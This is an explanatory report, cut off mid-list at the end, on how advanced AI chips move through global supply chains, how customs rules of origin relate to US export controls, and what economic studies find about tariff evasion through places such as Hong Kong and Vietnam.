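# Rules of Origin, Transshipment and the Leakage of AI Chips Around Export Controls

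## How AI chips are made, shipped and controlled

Advanced AI chips are data-centre processors that companies link together by the thousand to train and run artificial intelligence systems. Most come from Nvidia, a Californian company whose H100 chip of 2022 has become the usual unit for counting computing capacity. The United States restricts sales of these chips to China and some other countries through export controls, which are laws that require sellers to get government permission before sending certain goods to certain places or people. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the US Commerce Department, writes and enforces the controls on commercial goods.

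Many chips reach China despite export controls, often through a third country. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that the computing capacity smuggled into China through the end of 2025 was equivalent to 660,000 H100s, with a 90% range from 290,000 to 1.6 million. The middle figure would be about a third of China's total AI computing capacity.

US export controls on chips are mostly based on destination. A chip may go to Japan, for example, but needs a licence to go to China. It may cross several borders before anyone switches it on, changing owner along the way, and it may never enter the United States. Somebody has to apply a rule about the final destination at every earlier stop, and it is often unclear who that should be.

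### From design file to data centre

Nvidia designs processors of the H100's generation largely in California and owns the designs, but it has no chip factories. The first thing to leave the United States is therefore a set of design files, which Nvidia sends to Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC), the world's largest contract chipmaker. No goods pass through customs at this stage, but sending controlled technical data abroad counts as an export under US law.

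TSMC takes months to print the design onto silicon wafers, each of which holds a few dozen large processors. In packaging, TSMC or a specialist firm cuts up the wafer, mounts each processor beside stacks of very fast memory (mostly South Korean), seals the assembly and tests it. Nvidia buys the wafers and pays for the packaging, so it usually owns the finished chip, even though its employees may never have handled it. The documents at this stage are purchase orders, delivery notes and test records, plus customs declarations for any imported parts.

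The foreign direct product rule extends US controls to certain foreign-made goods, including chips, that depend on US technology, software or equipment. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025) also set out checks for contract chip factories and packaging firms to carry out.

Next, a contract manufacturer mounts the packaged chips on a circuit board, commonly eight to a board for a large server, and Nvidia sells the board. Its direct customers include distributors, makers of add-in boards and "original design manufacturers", firms that build servers for other companies to use or sell. Nvidia's ownership normally ends with that sale. The first buyer's address is a poor guide to where the chip will end up. In *Segment Information*, part of its annual report for the year to January 2026, Nvidia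 estimated that 76% of its data-centre revenue from customers headquartered in Taiwan was attributable to end customers in the United States and Europe. The figure is an estimate, which suggests that even Nvidia has no exact record of where its chips go.

The server maker now owns the board. It adds ordinary processors, memory, network cards, power supplies and cooling at a factory, which may be in Taiwan, elsewhere in Asia, in Mexico or in the United States. It sells the finished server to a cloud company, or to a distributor or reseller who finds the final buyer. The sales contract sets when ownership passes. A freight forwarder, a firm that arranges transport for others, usually books the flight and often files the declarations.

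Several documents accompany the crate. The commercial invoice gives the seller, buyer and price, and the packing list gives the contents. The air waybill is the carrier's receipt and names the consignee, the party due to receive the goods. Each border crossing requires a customs declaration.

If the server leaves from the United States, the exporter or forwarder also files its details, including the ultimate consignee and any licence number, in the Automated Export System, a government database. The invoice for controlled goods like these must state that the US government has authorised them only for the destination and user named on it. A server flown from a Taiwanese factory to Malaysia gets a Taiwanese export declaration and a Malaysian import declaration, but nobody files anything in the American database, even where American rules govern the sale. Unless someone applies for a licence,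 BIS may have no record of the shipment.

All of this depends on people filling in the forms truthfully. *Managing Export Control Risks in the AI Chip Ecosystem*, by the law firm Morrison Foerster, describes cases in which prosecutors allege that sellers declared AI chips as "adapters", or named a freight forwarder as the ultimate consignee when it was only passing the goods along.

Even after a chip is delivered to a data centre, it can be unclear who has it. The company that owns the servers may rent data-centre space from a second company and rent out computing time to a third in another country.

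### When a shipment needs a licence

Whether a seller needs a licence generally depends on what the item is, which country it is going to, who will use it and what for.

BIS keeps a list of controlled goods, each with an Export Control Classification Number (ECCN). Advanced AI chips fall under 3A090, and computers and boards containing them under 4A090. Chips are classified mainly by their total processing performance (TPP), which is roughly the number of operations a chip can perform per second, in trillions, multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it works on. The main threshold is 4,800. An H100 can perform about 1,979 trillion 8-bit operations per second, so its TPP is about 1,979 × 8, or 15,800. The H20, which Nvidia developed for China to comply with the earlier limits, can perform about 296 trillion, for a TPP of roughly 2,400. Smaller chips can also be controlled if their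 performance is high enough for their silicon area.

Goods that US export law covers but that are not on the list get the label EAR99, after the Export Administration Regulations, and can go to most places without a licence. This gives smugglers a reason to use the label for goods that are on the list. Morrison Foerster cites a complaint in which prosecutors allege that a California company used it for controlled AI chips.

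The second fact is the destination. The regulations sort countries into groups, and the most important one here is Country Group D:5, the countries under a US arms embargo, which include China. For export control purposes, Hong Kong counts as part of China, while the rules list Macau separately.

An export can need a licence because of who will use it, even if the destination country does not trigger the requirement. A seller needs a licence to send an advanced AI chip to a company anywhere in the world if that company, or its ultimate parent, has its headquarters in Macau or a D:5 country. For example, a seller needs one to ship to a Chinese firm's subsidiary in Singapore. BIS also publishes an Entity List of organisations that face special restrictions. A sale that is otherwise allowed can also need a licence if the seller knows that the buyer plans to use the goods for a restricted purpose.

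A licence requirement, unlike a ban, lets exporters apply for permission. BIS decides applications under a stated policy, which may be case-by-case review or a "presumption of denial", meaning the applicant should expect a refusal.

These tests apply to exports, reexports and in-country transfers, each of which can need its own licence under US law. If a server goes from California to a buyer in Singapore, that is an export. If the buyer later sends it to Malaysia, that is a reexport, a shipment of a controlled item from one foreign country to another. If the Malaysian owner then hands it to a different company in the same country, that is an in-country transfer, and so is a change in what the server is used for.

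Transshipment means moving goods through a third country on the way to their destination. It is lawful and very common because cargo follows available flight routes. US law treats a server that passes through Singapore on its way to Thailand as an export to Thailand. Diversion means sending a controlled item to a user, use or country other than the one authorised or declared, which is at least a breach of the rules and may be an offence. A diverted server and a transshipped one can sit in the same warehouse with the same kind of papers and differ in what someone intends to do with them next.

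### Customs and BIS

Customs agencies collect duty and check declarations. BIS grants or refuses export licences and pursues civil penalties, while the Department of Justice prosecutes people who knowingly break the rules. US Customs and Border Protection can help enforce export controls by examining and detaining outgoing cargo at American ports and airports. Abroad, customs work is mostly separate from the enforcement of American export controls. A Malaysian customs officer applies Malaysian law and does not ordinarily consider whether an American agency would have licensed the shipment.

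Customs and export controls also use different codes. Customs declarations use the Harmonized System (HS), which gives every traded good a code whose first six digits are the same worldwide. A bare processor usually falls under 8542.31 and a server under heading 8471, which covers computers in general. The HS code depends on the type of good, while the ECCN depends on what the good can do. An office server and a server with eight H100s can share an HS code, so an officer who reads "8471.50" on a declaration can tell that the crate holds a computer but not how fast it is. There is therefore no fixed conversion between the two systems for such goods. US export filings include both codes when the goods have an ECCN on the control list, but a declaration in a third country need not include the ECCN.

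Customs services probably also have less financial reason to inspect a crate of servers than a crate of cigarettes. Under the Information Technology Agreement, a World Trade Organization pact, most large trading economies charge no duty on computers and chips, so they lose no duty revenue when a server is falsely described.

### The controls since 2022

In August 2022 the US government told Nvidia by letter that it needed a licence to sell its A100 and H100 chips to China. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) followed on 7 October 2022 with the first general rule on advanced AI chips for China. A year later, as Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *More Products and Countries Added to Export Restrictions on Advanced Chips* records, BIS kept the China-wide licence requirement and extended the controls, with effect from 17 November 2023. That requirement still stands. In April 2025 the government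 told Nvidia that the H20 needed a licence too. Washington reversed course in July, but according to Epoch AI China then restricted H20 imports itself. In January 2026 BIS opened a conditional route for the more powerful H200. The latest rule, BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), took effect on 19 November 2026. It adds licence requirements for five countries with a high risk of diversion and for data centres that rent large amounts of computing capacity to Chinese companies. It also replaces the term "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence", or SI, and formally withdraws the AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing scheme of January 2025 that BIS never enforced.

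The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) allows case-by-case review of applications to send the H200 and comparable chips to China only if the chips are exported from the United States. Reexports, which ship from any other country, still face a presumption of denial. TSMC makes the H200 in Taiwan, so a chip bound for China must go to the United States first to qualify for that review. There an independent laboratory tests a sample from each batch to confirm the specifications, and the importer pays a 25% tariff. The seller must also certify that its total shipments of the product to China and Macau will be no more than half of what it ships to customers for use in the United States. One effect of the detour is that chips that would otherwise never have entered the country pass through US customs.

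Few chips had taken this route by the summer. EconoTimes' *U.S. Records Show Approvals for More Than 879,000 AI Chips* (2026) describes records released by a House committee. They show licences for more than 879,000 Nvidia and AMD chips between December 2025 and May 2026, all marked "Approved, not shipped". In July the US commerce official Jeffrey Kessler told Congress that only a "very small quantity" had reached mainland China and Hong Kong, according to *US says Nvidia’s H200 exports to China remain ‘trivial’ despite approvals* (Quaggin, 2026). By then the obstacle was at least partly on the Chinese side. *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (James, 2026) reported first deliveries in August, under import permissions that Beijing was granting case by case.

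On 17 November Nvidia's interim chief executive, Colette Kress, said that the company was no longer shipping licensed chips of this generation to China, after selling $2.4 billion of them there in the quarter to 25 October. AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026), a Reuters story, adds that Kress gave no reason, and that about 600,000 H200s were in storage in Hong Kong because Beijing had withheld approval for large-scale imports.

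Those two figures are hard to reconcile. Nvidia's $2.4 billion in sales works out to $4,000 for each of the 600,000 chips, but the older H100 cost about $25,000 in the larger smuggling cases that Epoch AI lists. At that price, the sales would cover fewer than 100,000 chips. Nvidia may have booked much of the Hong Kong stock as sales to server makers elsewhere, or not yet booked it, or the chip count may be too high.

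US export control law treats a chip in Hong Kong as already in China, but mainland Chinese customs treats it as not yet imported, because Hong Kong is a separate customs territory.

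## Where a chip counts as coming from: customs origin and export control law

Customs services give every import a country of origin, because tariffs and trade statistics depend on it. Origin is harder to determine for a server than for coffee beans, because the server's processor may combine a Californian design, Taiwanese silicon and Korean memory, and a Mexican factory may have assembled the server. US export controls mostly don't depend on customs origin. BIS needs to know whether American law covers the item, so a server that counts as Mexican or Taiwanese at the border can still need an American licence.

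### The customs tests

Customs lawyers use "wholly obtained" for goods that come entirely from one country, such as crops and ore, and no AI chip qualifies. For goods with parts or processing from several countries, the common test is substantial transformation, under which a good originates in the last country where processing made it a new article with a different name, character or use. American courts weigh all the evidence in each case, so their decisions can be hard to predict.

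Change of tariff heading is a more mechanical test. A factory confers origin if its product falls under a different HS heading (the first four digits of the code) from the foreign materials that went into it. Baking imported flour (1101) into bread (1905) passes the test, but putting imported bread into a new bag doesn't, because the heading is still 1905.

Value-added tests require a minimum share of the product's value to come from the country or trade bloc. One formula in the United States-Mexico-Canada Agreement (USMCA) takes the price of the good, subtracts the value of materials from outside the bloc, and divides the result by the price. U.S. Customs and Border Protection (CBP) has ruled on a product with about 91,500 components that sold for $1.99 million. Parts from the member countries cost $609,697 and parts from elsewhere cost $521,658. The formula gives a regional share of (1,990,000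 − 521,658) / 1,990,000, or about 74%. The share would be 54% if only parts were counted, because the formula also credits labour, overheads and profit to the region.

A country can also assign the same good two origins at once, because it uses two sets of rules. Preferential rules determine whether the good gets a lower duty under a trade agreement, and non-preferential rules cover most other purposes, including punitive tariffs and quotas. World Trade Organization members have never agreed on a common set of non-preferential rules, so each country applies its own.

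### American rulings on chips and servers

In a March 2026 ruling, *The classification, country of origin, and eligibility under the United States-Mexico-Canada Agreement*, U.S. Customs and Border Protection applied both sets of rules to the GB300 NVL72, a rack-sized Nvidia AI server that the manufacturer Pegatron wanted to assemble in Mexico. Eighteen compute trays arrive in Mexico from Taiwan, each with two ordinary processors and four AI processors. Workers slide the trays into a rack, add cooling, a power module and a network switch, run the cables and test the result.

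CBP decided that the trays give the machine its character and that the Mexican work does not turn them into something new, so the rack counts as Taiwanese for punitive tariffs. It also fails the USMCA's ordinary tests, because the trays that enter Mexico and the finished server that leaves fall under the same subheading, 8471.50. But a separate clause of the agreement deems "digital processing units" under that subheading to be originating goods if they arrive from a member country, so the rack is still eligible for North American preference.

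More work on the electronics can change the country of origin. In U.S. Customs and Border Protection's *The country of origin of gaming laptops*, officials treated the motherboard assembly as the dominant component because it holds and connects the processor and memory. The agency's *The country of origin of a PC gaming console* (2026) assigns Valve's Steam Machine, a small gaming computer with a graphics processor, to Thailand. No factory in Thailand can make such a processor, so a computer's country of origin can differ from that of its most advanced chip.

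Final assembly may have little effect on a product's origin. In *Notice of Issuance of Final Determination Concerning Trimble GNSS R12i Receiver* (2024), U.S. Customs and Border Protection treated a satellite-positioning receiver as American for government procurement, even though Trimble completes its assembly in Thailand. Loading software generally does not change origin either, though the agency has made an exception for USB drives whose makers wrote and installed the firmware in Israel.

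The courts have shifted on how much assembly is enough to confer origin. The accounting firm KPMG (2023) reads the 2016 *Energizer* decision to mean that assembly could not confer origin if the foreign parts already had a predetermined use. Nearly every part of a server has a predetermined use. In 2023 the US trade court took a broader view in *Cyber Power*, a case about power supplies that a company assembled in the Philippines from mostly Chinese parts. The court acknowledged that the test is difficult to apply and, according to another KPMG note (2023), rejected an approach based only on whether the essential component has changed. CBP's reasoning about the GB300 trays still relies heavily on one component.

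American law is less clear on whether a chip originates where its wafer is made or where it is packaged. *Texas Instruments v. United States* (1982), which CBP still cites for the general test, concerned circuits that the company finished in Taiwan from imported silicon slices and then mounted on a board for a camera. The court treated the results as new articles, which suggests that packaging can confer origin. The question makes no practical difference when both steps happen in Taiwan, but it would for a wafer that TSMC made in Arizona and packaged in Taiwan.

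### China's wafer rule

In April 2025, China was imposing 125% retaliatory tariffs on American goods, so a chip's origin could more than double its price. That month, the state-backed China Semiconductor Industry Association told its members to declare the place of wafer fabrication as the origin of imported chips, whether or not they were packaged. The notice based this on the non-preferential rules of origin and a change in the four-digit tariff code, according to the translation in Geopolitechs' *The Impact of the Tariff War on China’s Semiconductor Market*.

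The derivation depends on how the HS classifies silicon. A blank wafer prepared for electronics falls under heading 3818. Once it has circuits on it, the wafer falls under 8542, the heading for integrated circuits, even before it is cut. Fabrication therefore changes the heading, but cutting and packaging do not, because the product stays under 8542 throughout.

TMTPost's *China Introduces New Rules on Chip Origin Certification* (2025) reports that before the notice, importers often took the origin from the product label and officials applied looser criteria. SMM's *Urgent Notice on Determining Origin of Semiconductor Products* (2025) records that the association wanted importers to have purchase-order documents ready for customs to check. The notice cites customs regulations but was issued by an industry body, so it is good evidence of what importers had to do but weaker evidence of how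 customs would decide a disputed case.

The rule favoured American companies whose chips are made abroad. InnovationAus' *US outsourced chipmakers will escape China's tariffs* names Qualcomm among the chip designers that benefited, while Trivium China's *China says 125% tariff will hit US-origin chips* identifies Texas Instruments and Intel, which fabricate in the United States, as the companies exposed. By the same logic, an Nvidia processor made in TSMC's Taiwanese factories is a Taiwanese product to Chinese customs, though the US government can still forbid its sale to China.

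### When US export controls cover a foreign-made good

The first question in export control is whether an item is "subject to the EAR", the Export Administration Regulations. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Scope of the Export Administration Regulations* sets out the tests. The regulations generally cover anything in the United States, including goods passing through, and US-origin goods wherever they are. They also cover foreign-made goods with enough controlled American content and certain foreign goods that depend on American technology.

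The content test is the *de minimis* rule. For most destinations, a foreign-made good comes under US law if controlled American parts make up more than 25% of its value. The threshold is 10% for a few heavily sanctioned countries. A German machine worth $100,000 is normally outside the rules if it contains $20,000 of controlled American parts, but would be inside them with $30,000.

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *De minimis Rules Guidelines* counts a part as controlled only if sending it to the finished product's destination would require a licence or a formal exception from one. Parts eligible for one broad exception do not count. The same machine can therefore have a low controlled share when shipped to Japan and a high one when shipped to China.

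Some goods get no de minimis allowance. Under the Bureau of Industry and Security's *De minimis U.S. content*, US export controls apply to a foreign-made computer above a set performance level, whatever its percentage of American content, if it contains certain controlled American chips and is going to one of a group of countries that includes China.

The *de minimis* percentage is irrelevant for most Nvidia chips. The calculation counts American parts and bundled software inside a good, and a processor made by TSMC in Taiwan is a foreign-made part, no matter how much of its value comes from design work in California.

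The foreign direct product rule can bring a chip made abroad under American export controls. The version for advanced computing sets two conditions. The chip must be the direct product of listed American technology or software, or come from a factory whose essential equipment is such a product. It must also meet the performance description of a controlled chip or computer. TSMC's factories depend on American chipmaking equipment, so its most powerful processors meet both conditions. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), the November 2026 rule kept the worldwide scope of this provision.

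The November 2026 rule also introduced a "see-through" provision, which treats a controlled chip as controlled even after someone has built it into a foreign product. The provision is part of the rule's control on data centres that serve companies from Macau or an arms-embargoed country such as China. The threshold is 12 million TPP, about 760 H100s, at one data centre or across linked ones. Morrison Foerster explain that a seller who knows of such a use cannot rely on the *de minimis* percentage for US-origin items at any point in the supply chain.

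Processing abroad can change a chip's customs origin without releasing it from US export control. Mounting a Taiwanese processor in a Mexican server may make the whole machine Mexican for tariff purposes. The processor remains under US export control because its performance is unchanged and it was made with American equipment.

### One processor, two borders

Suppose that TSMC makes and packages a processor of the H200's class in Taiwan. A manufacturer in Mexico mounts it on a board, builds the board into a server and sells the server to a data centre in Malaysia. Each country applies its own origin rules, and CBP's rulings do not bind Mexico or Malaysia, but the likely answers look like this:

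| Border | Good and HS code | Likely customs origin | ECCN | What the customs officer can see |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leaving Taiwan | Packaged processor, 8542.31 | Taiwan | 3A090.a | Description, value and Mexican buyer |
| Entering Mexico | Packaged processor, 8542.31 | Taiwan | 3A090.a | The same, plus declared origin, but not the server's eventual buyer |
| Leaving Mexico | Server, 8471.50 | Mexico | 4A090.a | Description, value and Malaysian consignee, but not necessarily the ECCN |
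| Entering Malaysia | Server, 8471.50 | Mexico, if the importer declares it so | 4A090.a | Description, value and importer, but not any later buyer |

If the Mexican factory only installed finished trays from Taiwan in racks, the GB300 ruling suggests that the server would still count as Taiwanese. If the processor left Taiwan already mounted on a board, its HS code would probably be 8473.30, for computer parts. Either change would alter how the shipment appears in trade statistics, but not whether it needs an American licence.

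The ECCN can also vary, because some AI chips and servers have another controlled feature, such as encryption, that puts them in a different entry on the list. In 2023, BIS added a paragraph ending in ".z" to nine ECCNs to cover such items (Federal Register, 2023). According to the current regulations as reproduced by CustomsMobile, the codes for AI hardware in licence applications are 3A090.a, 4A090.a and seven .z entries, including 5A992.z. An exporter who knows only about 4A090 could therefore miss a controlled server.

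The controlled server may look to customs officers like any office server from the same factory. The sale to Mexico would not ordinarily need a BIS licence, unless the buyer had, for instance, a Chinese parent. The sale to Malaysia has needed one since 19 November 2026, with an exclusion for qualifying customers that have US headquarters or a US-headquartered ultimate parent. BIS gets the ECCN, the purchase order and the name of the end user only if the Mexican seller applies for a licence, and even then it does not see the crate.

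Malaysia has its own permit rule for AI chips of "US origin", but these customs forms list the chips' origin as Taiwan or Mexico.

### The H200 tariff route

The 25% charge on H200 chips bound for China is legally an import tariff, though it works like an export tax. President Trump imposed it on 14 January 2026 under Section 232 of the Trade Expansion Act of 1962, which lets a president restrict imports that threaten national security. The proclamation, published in the Federal Register as *Adjusting Imports of Semiconductors, Semiconductor Manufacturing Equipment, and Their Derivative Products* (2026), took effect the next day.

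The proclamation taxes imports, so its tariff reaches a China-bound H200 only because BIS's licensing policy requires the chip to enter the United States first. The proclamation exempts imports for American data centres, repairs, research, start-ups, public bodies, and consumer and civil industrial uses. White & Case's *President Trump orders narrowly targeted 25% Section 232 tariff* summarises the duty as falling on goods "not intended for use in the United States".

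An importer who re-exports goods can often reclaim the duty, a refund known as drawback, but the proclamation rules this out. It also requires importers who bring covered chips into a foreign trade zone, where goods can be held without duty being paid, to fix the chips' tariff status on arrival. The duty is still due only when goods are "entered for consumption", the formal step that releases them into the American market. Goods that go straight from a zone to a foreign buyer are not normally entered for consumption. Whether a China-bound chip could avoid the tariff this way would depend on the conditions of its licence and on how CBP applies the proclamation.

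The duty's unusual design probably has a constitutional reason. The US Constitution forbids taxes on exports, while Section 232 gives the president wide power over imports. A challenger could argue that, because of the exemptions, the duty applies to little except exports. The government could answer that the importer owes the duty when the chip arrives, whether or not it is later exported. The government's argument fits the text better, though the challenger's fairly describes how the policy works.

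To identify the AI chips subject to the tariff, customs has to check that a product falls under HS subheading 8471.50, 8471.80 or 8473.30 and meets performance specifications, according to Cassidy Levy Kent's *Initial Section 232 Actions on Semiconductors, Critical Minerals Announced*. An accompanying fact sheet names Nvidia's H200 and AMD's MI325X as the targets. The listed subheadings do not include 8542.31, the usual code for a bare processor, so the duty applies to computers, processing units and parts such as boards.

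Very little of the trade under those codes pays the tariff. *Exemption that shields US$143 billion of US server imports* (Hsiao, 2026) reports that $143.2 billion of computer processing units entered the United States in the first half of 2026 with no meaningful tariff paid, because of the data-centre exemption. The Commerce Department owed the president an update on that market by 1 July but had still not published it by late August, according to *What the US semiconductor tariff does and does not currently touch* (Stan, 2026). Broader chip tariffs remain a threat. *Samsung, SK caught in US chip tariff crossfire* (Lee, 2026) reports that Trump warned in early December of rates up to 300%, depending on the industry, for companies that do not build factories in America.

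The China route is legally open, but Nvidia has stopped shipping through it. According to ABC News' *Treasury secretary says no further restrictions needed for Nvidia chip exports* (2026), Nvidia and AMD had applied for 21 licences to sell more than 3.4 million chips, about four times the number that BIS approved. If the tariff was charged on the full sale price of all $2.4 billion of Nvidia's licensed sales in the quarter to October, the Treasury collected about $600 million.

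### Whether rules of origin are a loophole

Rules of origin give companies a lawful way to avoid tariffs. A company facing a US duty on Chinese goods can move enough of its production to Thailand that the goods count as Thai, and it can ask CBP in advance how much work would be enough. This can be seen as a loophole or as the ordinary operation of a tariff on one country, but either way the company doesn't have to lie about where its goods come from.

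The claim is much weaker for advanced AI chips and export controls. Assembly in Mexico or Malaysia does not change the facts that determine whether a chip needs a licence, and the foreign direct product rule covers chips that do not count as American under any customs test.

Some tests in export law resemble rules of origin, and they leave gaps. A foreign-made product with a small share of American parts can fall below the *de minimis* threshold. A powerful chip could fall outside the foreign direct product rule if the factory that made it used none of the listed American technology. These gaps matter more for China's own chip industry than for Nvidia processors from Taiwan.

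The smuggling cases also suggest that a new customs origin does not free a chip from export control. In the schemes that Morrison Foerster describes, prosecutors allege that sellers put fictitious brand labels on chips, called the chips "contactor controllers" and wrote fake contracts for customers in Malaysia and Thailand. The sellers would have had little reason to take those risks if changing a chip's customs origin were enough. This evidence is limited, because someone who had found a lawful route would not appear in a criminal case.

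Many companies thought Chinese firms could lawfully rent computing time in foreign data centres, whatever the origin of the chips. The November 2026 rule now restricts this practice. BIS also suggests that some earlier arrangements may have broken existing rules, a position that Morrison Foerster calls contestable.

Physical diversion succeeds mostly because of limits on what officials can observe. US law already forbids shipping an H100 server from Malaysia to China without a license, but an officer at the Malaysian border may be unable to distinguish its papers from those of a lawful shipment. A stricter rule of origin would change one box on the form but would not help the officer identify the processor inside the server.

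A more specific tariff code might help more. Countries can add their own subdivisions to the shared six-digit codes, so Malaysia or Singapore could create a separate line for computers above a performance threshold, much as the United States has done for the H200 tariff. Importers would then have to state whether a server qualifies, and a false answer would break local customs law as well as American export law. To catch false answers, customs officers would still have to open some crates and know how to identify the boards inside.

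## What economists have found about tariff evasion through third countries

No customs service knows how many false declarations it misses. Economists look for signs of them in trade statistics, which the exporting and importing countries compile separately for the same shipments. Most of this research is about tariffs. The sanctions on Russia since 2022 resemble the chip controls more closely than tariffs do, because they ban many sales outright.

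### The evasion gap

Economists call the two countries' records of one trade flow mirror statistics. The evasion gap for a product is the difference between them:

gap = log(exports reported by the origin country) − log(imports reported by the destination country)

If Hong Kong reports sending $10 million of a product to China, and China reports receiving $8 million of it from Hong Kong, the gap is the natural logarithm of 10/8, or about 0.22. When the gap is small, it is close to a percentage difference.

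A gap by itself proves little. Import values usually include freight and insurance while export values do not, goods that leave in December may arrive in January, and officials make mistakes. Fisman and Wei (2004), in *Tax Rates and Tax Evasion*, got around this by asking whether the gap was larger for products with higher taxes. Innocent errors should be about as common for a heavily taxed product as for a lightly taxed one, but evasion pays better when the tax is high. Their basic regression was:

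gap<sub>k</sub> = α + β × tax<sub>k</sub> + ε<sub>k</sub>

Here *k* is a product, the tax is China's tariff plus its value-added tax, α captures errors common to all products, and ε is the remainder for each product. If importers evade, β should be positive.

Fisman and Wei used data on Hong Kong's direct exports to China in 1998, when Chinese tariff rates stayed constant, for 1,663 products at the six-digit HS level. They estimated β at 2.93, so each extra percentage point of tax widened the gap by about 3%. On this estimate, if two products had the same true trade but one was taxed at 30% and the other at 40%, China would record about 25% less of the second. The average gap was negative, apparently because Chinese customs sometimes credited Hong Kong with goods that had only passed through it. These errors don't undermine the result as long as they are unrelated to the tax rate.

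The estimate also implies that raising the tax rate beyond a certain point reduces revenue. If true imports stay fixed, revenue is proportional to *t* × e<sup>−β*t*</sup>, where *t* is the tax rate, and peaks at *t* = 1/β, or about 33% with β near 3. China's average rate was 36%, so Fisman and Wei concluded that a further increase would probably bring in less money.

An importer can understate the price, understate the quantity or declare the wrong product. To detect wrong declarations, Fisman and Wei added the average tax on similar products under the same four-digit heading to their regression. Its coefficient was between −3 and −4.6, so for a given tax on a product, more of it went missing when similar products were taxed less. Importers seem to have relabelled goods as similar products with lower taxes. When Fisman and Wei compared quantities instead of values, they found no evidence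 that importers understated the total number of goods. They also found some evidence that importers understated prices.

In furniture, for example, the average gap in 1996 was 64% higher for the most heavily taxed products within each heading than for the least taxed. After China made its furniture taxes uniform in 1997, the difference fell to about 3%.

Legal exemptions provided another check on whether high-tariff goods were simply harder to count. For products that were fully exempt from tariffs, a higher official rate had no effect on the gap. If counting were the problem, the gap should also have grown with the official rate for exempt products.

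Evasion hardly changed with the tax rate when rates were low, rose steeply above about 34%, then levelled off. Fisman and Wei suggest that evasion may have a fixed cost, such as a penalty that doesn't depend on the amount evaded, which would make it worthwhile only above a certain tax rate.

### Hong Kong's middlemen

Much of Hong Kong's trade is in goods that other countries ship through it to China, which makes it what economists call an entrepôt. Fisman, Moustakerski and Wei (2008), in *Outsourcing Tariff Evasion*, asked whether traders sent some of these goods through Hong Kong to avoid Chinese tariffs. Between 1996 and 2001, China charged the same rate whether goods came directly or through Hong Kong, so the tariff gave traders no lawful reason to choose the indirect route.

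For each product, the economists calculated the share of 29 countries' exports to China that went indirectly, through Hong Kong. This share was 0.29 percentage points higher for each additional percentage point of tariff. The average tariff was about 19%, which corresponds to 5.5 points of the average indirect share of 23%, so they attributed almost a quarter of the indirect trade to evasion.

That figure is probably a high estimate. It comes largely from comparing different products, which may differ in ways other than their tariffs. When the economists compared each product only with itself as its tariff changed, the coefficient fell to 0.11 or 0.17, depending on the method. By the same arithmetic, evasion would account for roughly 9% to 14% of the indirect trade.

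The pattern survived several checks. It was absent among products that nearly all entered China tariff-free. It held both for standardised goods and for goods whose quality a middleman might need to inspect. *Offshoring Tariff Evasion*, an earlier version of the paper, also looked at goods shipped through Singapore, where there was less scope for evasion, and found no such correlation.

Some middlemen apparently sold evasion as a service, so exporters didn't need to know how to get goods past Chinese customs themselves. According to a US Department of Agriculture report cited by Fisman and colleagues, bringing a 40-foot container of fresh fruit from Hong Kong to the Pearl River Delta through "unofficial channels" cost $4,000 to $6,000, usually much less than the official route.

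The data cover only goods that Hong Kong officials recorded. Goods smuggled out without papers appear in neither country's statistics. Fisman and colleagues mention this as a possible reason why the measured effect weakened at very high tariffs, where outright smuggling may have been more attractive.

### Rerouting through Vietnam

The tariffs the United States imposed on Chinese goods in 2018 and 2019 depended on the goods' country of origin, which gave evaders a reason to declare a false one. Vietnam was an obvious choice. Its exports to the United States rose from $49.1 billion in 2018 to $101.9 billion in 2021, and its imports from China also grew quickly.

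Relabeling Chinese goods as Vietnamese would produce that pattern, but so would legitimate relocation. A company that moves a factory from China to Vietnam often keeps buying Chinese parts, so national totals rise in both cases, even though the relocated factory's products really do come from Vietnam.

Iyoha, Malesky and colleagues, in *Exports in Disguise*, used records of individual shipments to look for the same product entering from China and leaving for the United States. For each eight-digit product code and each quarter, they calculated:

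rerouted share = min(exports to the US, imports from China) ÷ exports to the US

If a place imports $3 million of a product from China and exports $5 million of it to the United States, the measure counts $3 million, or 60% of the exports, as rerouted. The "place" can be the whole country, one province or one firm, and the choice matters a great deal:

| Where the product must enter and leave | Rerouted share of exports to the US, 2018 | Rerouted share, 2021 |
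|---|---|---|
| Anywhere in Vietnam | 15.1% | 18.2% |
| The same province | 5.8% | 7.4% |
| The same firm | 1.4% | 1.8% |

The estimate of rerouted trade can only fall when imports and exports are matched within smaller areas. Suppose one province imports $6 million of yarn from China and exports none, while another exports $6 million of yarn and imports none. The national measure counts $6 million as rerouted, and the provincial measure counts nothing. Vietnam's trade in combed wool yarn followed a similar pattern in 2021. Clothing makers in two provinces used most of the Chinese yarn, and a Swiss-owned factory in a third province produced most of the yarn that went to the United States.

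A single firm, on the other hand, is probably too small a unit, because one company can import the goods and pass them to another that exports them. *The China Wash* (Freund, 2025) describes a case in Thailand in which the importer of Chinese steering hoses and their supposed manufacturer had the same owners and shared a building. Iyoha and colleagues prefer the provincial measure for this reason. By that measure, rerouting accounted for 8.8% of the growth in Vietnam's exports to the United States between 2018 and 2021, Chinese parts and materials in other goods for 20.4%, inputs from the rest of the world for 31.0%, and value added in Vietnam for 39.8%. The national measure puts the share from rerouting at 21.1%.

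These shares alone don't show that tariffs caused the rerouting, and all three measures had already reached more than three-quarters of their 2021 level in 2018. To isolate the tariffs' effect, Iyoha and colleagues compared products from China with the same products from other countries, before and after the US announcements. The average tariff increase, about 12.5 percentage points, raised the provincial measure by 1.74 points. Firms that first appeared in 2018 or later accounted for 92% of the increase in the firm-level measure, and Chinese- and Hong Kong-owned firms accounted for more than half of it.

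The measure can still undercount or overcount rerouting. It misses goods that enter through one province and leave from a neighbouring one, and grouping neighbouring provinces raised the estimated effect of the tariffs by about a third. It also misses products that get a new code after trivial assembly, even if customs would consider their origin unchanged. But it counts goods as rerouted if they undergo real work and keep the same code. A similar measure at the six-digit level would flag Pegatron's GB300 servers, whose trays and finished racks share a subheading, even though the company openly asked CBP how to declare them.

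Freund tried to separate the two explanations with public data. Her method flags a product as probably transshipped when it meets four conditions:

- The product faces one of the special US tariffs on China.
- The third country takes market share from China in the United States, while China gains share in the third country.
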